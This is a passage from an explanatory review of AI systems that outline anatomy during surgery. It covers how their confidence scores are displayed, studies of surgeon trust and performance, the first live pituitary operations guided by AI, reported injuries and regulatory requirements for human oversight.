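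EUREKA's overlay gave no confidence score, so participants knew only that the AI had recognised the regions it coloured. In Video A, it coloured part of the ureter but not the burned segment. Ryu and colleagues did not measure the overlay's accuracy on these clips, but they cite a Dice score of about 0.51 for a related ureter model. Dice measures the overlap between a predicted region and the true one, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match.

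An inaccurate overlay may therefore still have been useful. If colour helps by reminding surgeons that the ureter is nearby, hiding regions where the AI is unsure would remove some of the benefit. But hiding them could prevent mistakes if surgeons use the colour to learn exactly where the ureter runs. The study's results can't show which explanation is right, because the study did not include a group that saw colouring unrelated to the anatomy.

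One of the study's authors works for Anaut but took no part in the analysis. The company had funded earlier research by the lead author but did not fund this study.

### Which displays surgeons prefer

Colour alone gives no indication of which parts of an outline are doubtful. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, asked 47 neurosurgeons how they would like to see that information. Everyone saw the same still image from pituitary surgery with the anatomy outlined, accompanied by one of five additions at a time:

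- a certainty score, which gives one percentage for each structure;
- a certainty map, which colours each part of a structure by how sure the model is;
- a scene similarity score, which shows how closely the image resembles the training images;
- nearest neighbours, which shows two similar training images;
- a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that influenced the model most.

The surgeons rated each addition from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The certainty map averaged 4.18 and the certainty score 4.08, while the other three averaged between 3.62 and 3.80. The surgeons also ranked the two certainty displays significantly higher than the other three additions and the plain outline.

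Some surgeons said they wanted the map to show them where to look harder or check with another tool, such as an ultrasound probe that detects blood flow. Others found it too cluttered for live surgery. The score was quicker to read, but surgeons did not know what to do with it. One asked, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?" Another expected to accept a score of 80% if the other scores were in the 60s but reject it if they were in the 90s.

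The second comment describes a threshold that changes with what else is on the screen, but under Chow's rule the scores of neighbouring structures should not affect it. A display could help by showing a threshold chosen in advance for each structure, but someone would first have to measure how often outlines with a given score are wrong.

Khan, Adams and colleagues used made-up scores and colours and did not test whether any display improved decisions. Surgeons still rated the certainty score 4.38 out of 5 for showing how accurate the AI's prediction was, the highest rating for that quality, though they could not check whether it did. So a display can seem informative about accuracy before anyone has compared it with actual errors.

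Surgeons were less keen on the scene similarity score, although it addresses a weakness of the certainty score. Khan, Adams and colleagues point out that a score averaged from a model's probabilities reflects how ambiguous a scene is to the model, not how familiar it is. A model can give high probabilities in an operation quite unlike those it was trained on. Surgeons' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which displays will warn them, though a good one to which they will tolerate.

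### Testing confidence labels

In a related experiment, *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, Hudson, Khan and colleagues (2026) varied the display of confidence together with other information about the model. They randomly divided 70 clinicians into two groups, and 64 finished. Participants outlined the sella, the bony area that holds the pituitary gland, in six video clips, first on their own and then with the option of using an AI outline. One group saw a basic display. The other also saw labels showing how reliable the outline was, along with an explanation of the model and its earlier publications.

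The AI outlines got worse from clip to clip, except in the last one. After each clip, the participants rated their trust from 1 to 7:

| | Basic display | Confidence labels and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Median trust, best AI outline | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Median trust, worst AI outline | 3.67 | 3.00 |
| Median trust, final clip | 4.33 | 3.67 |

The extra information did not reduce trust when the AI was at its best but reduced it significantly when the AI was at its worst, as a good confidence display should. However, people received the labels and the explanation together, so either could have caused the difference. Even without labels, an explanation that warned people about the model's limits might have made them more sceptical when they saw a bad outline.

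Lower trust did not clearly improve the outlines participants drew, which matched the correct one about equally well in both groups on both the best and the worst AI clips. When the AI was inaccurate, outlines from the group with labels varied less in quality, with an interquartile range of 0.07 compared with 0.21 in the other group. Fewer people in the group with labels may have made large errors by following the AI, or the participants in that group may have been more alike.

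Adding two more groups, one with only the labels and one with only the explanation, would show which of them matters. Assigning the labels at random would also be a useful comparison. If trust fell just as much, participants would be reacting to the presence of a warning and not to its accuracy. Neither design would test a gate that withholds unreliable outlines, because every participant could still see the outline. Jabbour and colleagues tested withholding, but with written cases of respiratory failure.

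The pituitary system has also been tested in simulated surgery. *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* (2026) reports that 19 neurosurgeons removed tumours from realistic models, once with the AI and once without. Their average technique score was 19.79 with the AI and 17.32 without it. The surgeons could display the AI's confidence, but the trial did not test the effect of this option separately.

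The paper reports that the gain depended on experience, with trainees improving and experts remaining stable, but the average gains differ less than this suggests. The 15 trainees improved by 2.6 points, and the overall results imply that the four experts improved by about 2.0. Four experts are too few to establish whether the groups differed. The AI also raised average workload from 22.26 to 26.42, so any confidence display would need to be useful enough to warrant the attention it takes.

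### AI-guided pituitary surgery in London

In May 2026, surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London removed an 11-millimetre pituitary tumour while an AI system analysed the live video, according to *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* (Stanciuc, 2026). Euronews (2026) reports that the tumour had threatened the patient's sight and that his vision improved greatly after the operation.

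The hospital called this the first use of AI to support a neurosurgeon in real time during live surgery (Paone, 2026, *UK hospital touts 'first use' of AI to support neurosurgeon*). The surgeons claim more narrowly, in *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), that this was the first series of live neurosurgical operations in which AI traced structures pixel by pixel and researchers also studied the users and the patients' outcomes. They acknowledge that another group had already used AI to draw boxes around structures in pituitary surgery.

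The system traces the sella and, in later versions, the carotid arteries, which run close beside the sella and supply the brain with blood. The outlines stay off until the surgeon presses a foot pedal. They then appear on a second monitor, so the surgeon's main view does not change. A second pedal shows a confidence score beside the structure's name, such as "Sella: 92%".

The score is the average probability over the outlined region:

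c = (1/n) Σ pᵢ

Here n is the number of pixels the model has labelled as the structure, and pᵢ is the model's probability for pixel i. The system calculates this 24 times a second and smooths the result so the number does not flicker.

When the model was less sure, the percentage fell but the outline stayed on the screen. Khan, Mao and colleagues describe no score below which the system withheld an outline, so the surgeon had to decide whether to rely on it. The surgeon would see the percentage only after switching it on. The Pituitary Foundation, a patient charity, published an account it wrote with the operating surgeon, which says the score lets surgeons make well-informed decisions about how to use the outline. The scientific paper describes the score more cautiously, as a sign of the model's confidence and not a direct measure of accuracy.

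An average can hide uncertainty where it matters. If the model gave 85% of the pixels a probability of 0.99 and the other 15% a probability of 0.55, the screen would show 92%, even if the uncertain pixels all lay along the edge nearest the carotid artery. A certainty map would show where those pixels were. The average also includes only pixels that the model has labelled as part of the structure, so if the model missed an artery completely, the screen would show no score for it and no warning.

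In tests on recordings of 13 patients before the trial, the model found 88.0% of sella pixels but only 13.6% of carotid artery pixels. A surgeon could not have safely assumed that an unmarked area was free of arteries. The team then retrained the model on all 110 patients, including those 13, which left no unseen recordings for testing the retrained version before using it in surgery.

The system made the opposite error in the first operation of the series, which was apparently the one in the news. It marked part of the area over a carotid artery as sella, so a region that the surgeon must avoid appeared safe to open. Khan, Mao and colleagues report no injury and do not give the confidence score for this error. Without that score, readers cannot tell whether the system was confident in its mistake or whether its confidence was low enough that a gate could have withheld the outline.

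The team enrolled eight patients, but a computer fault kept the system from starting in two of the operations. Developers added outlines of the carotid arteries after the first session and updated the model between later ones. In the remaining operations, the carotid outlines ranged from satisfactory to only partly correct, and in one operation only the sella was visible. Instruments in front of the camera could distort the outlines. Each model update could change how confidence scores relate to errors, so a threshold chosen for the first model might not suit the last.

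Khan, Mao and colleagues found no complications caused by the AI and no significant distraction of the surgeon. Reviewers who did not know which operations had used the AI rated the surgeons' technique at an average of 27.2 out of 30 in the six operations with it and 27.0 in the two without it. But six operations are too few to rule out a high complication rate, since a rate of 39% would still produce no complications in six operations 5% of the time. One senior surgeon led the whole series, and the team used the system for training and education instead of relying on it for decisions.

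Users rated their trust in the system at a median of 4.3 out of 7. This seems reasonable because its carotid outlines were often unreliable, but Khan, Mao and colleagues did not compare trust moment by moment with the confidence score or with errors. They plan to study how surgeons respond to the score in larger trials.

### From published models to the operating room

Surgeons in Britain have also used EUREKA, during a bowel resection at St Mark's, a specialist bowel hospital. This was its first use outside Japan, according to The Independent's *UK-first operation uses AI tool dubbed an 'extra helping arm'* (2026). One of the surgeons told Sky News, in *Surgeons in UK use new tool powered by AI for first time* (2026), that people were still working out how to prove its benefit.

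In *Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding*, Carstens, Vasisht and colleagues reviewed 188 studies, published up to March 2025, of AI that recognises instruments or anatomy in minimally invasive abdominal surgery. Only 19 studies (10.1%) tested a model on existing recordings from another hospital or source, and only 11 (5.9%) tested one during real operations. All 11 examined technical feasibility, with one to 40 patients each.

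The low rate of outside testing is a serious problem for gates because a threshold that works at one hospital may fail at another. About 71% of the studies used data from a single institution. Nearly 30% split their data by frame rather than by patient, so frames from the same operation could appear in both training and testing. This tends to make a model look more accurate than it would be on a new patient, and can also make its confidence scores look more trustworthy.

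### Reports of injuries

The best-known reports of harm concern a different kind of navigation, the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the manufacturer added AI in 2021. After the change, the FDA received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were reportedly injured.

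Two patients who had strokes after surgery sued in Texas, alleging that the system had misled their surgeons. The company that now owns the system denied that there was credible evidence linking the AI to any injury. The FDA's reports justify an investigation, but they do not establish that AI caused the injuries. The reports can be incomplete, and their number depends partly on how many operations use a device. They also provide no evidence about confidence scores.

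### What regulators ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias. The article does not require a confidence score or specify when a system should withhold an answer.

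These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as their starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to a year.

In its 2022 guidance on decision support software, the US FDA warned that automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The second error is a risk when a system withholds low-confidence output without telling the surgeon. The FDA added that over-reliance is more likely when software gives a single answer or when time is short, and both can be true in surgery. It revised this guidance in January 2026. In separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how much of a task the device automates and how people will use its output. FDA guidance is not legally binding.

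A manufacturer could respond to such concerns with a written warning or a training session, but a similar instruction did not prevent missed treatments in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. Regulators would learn more from a test in which surgeons use the actual display, with some outputs wrong and others withheld.
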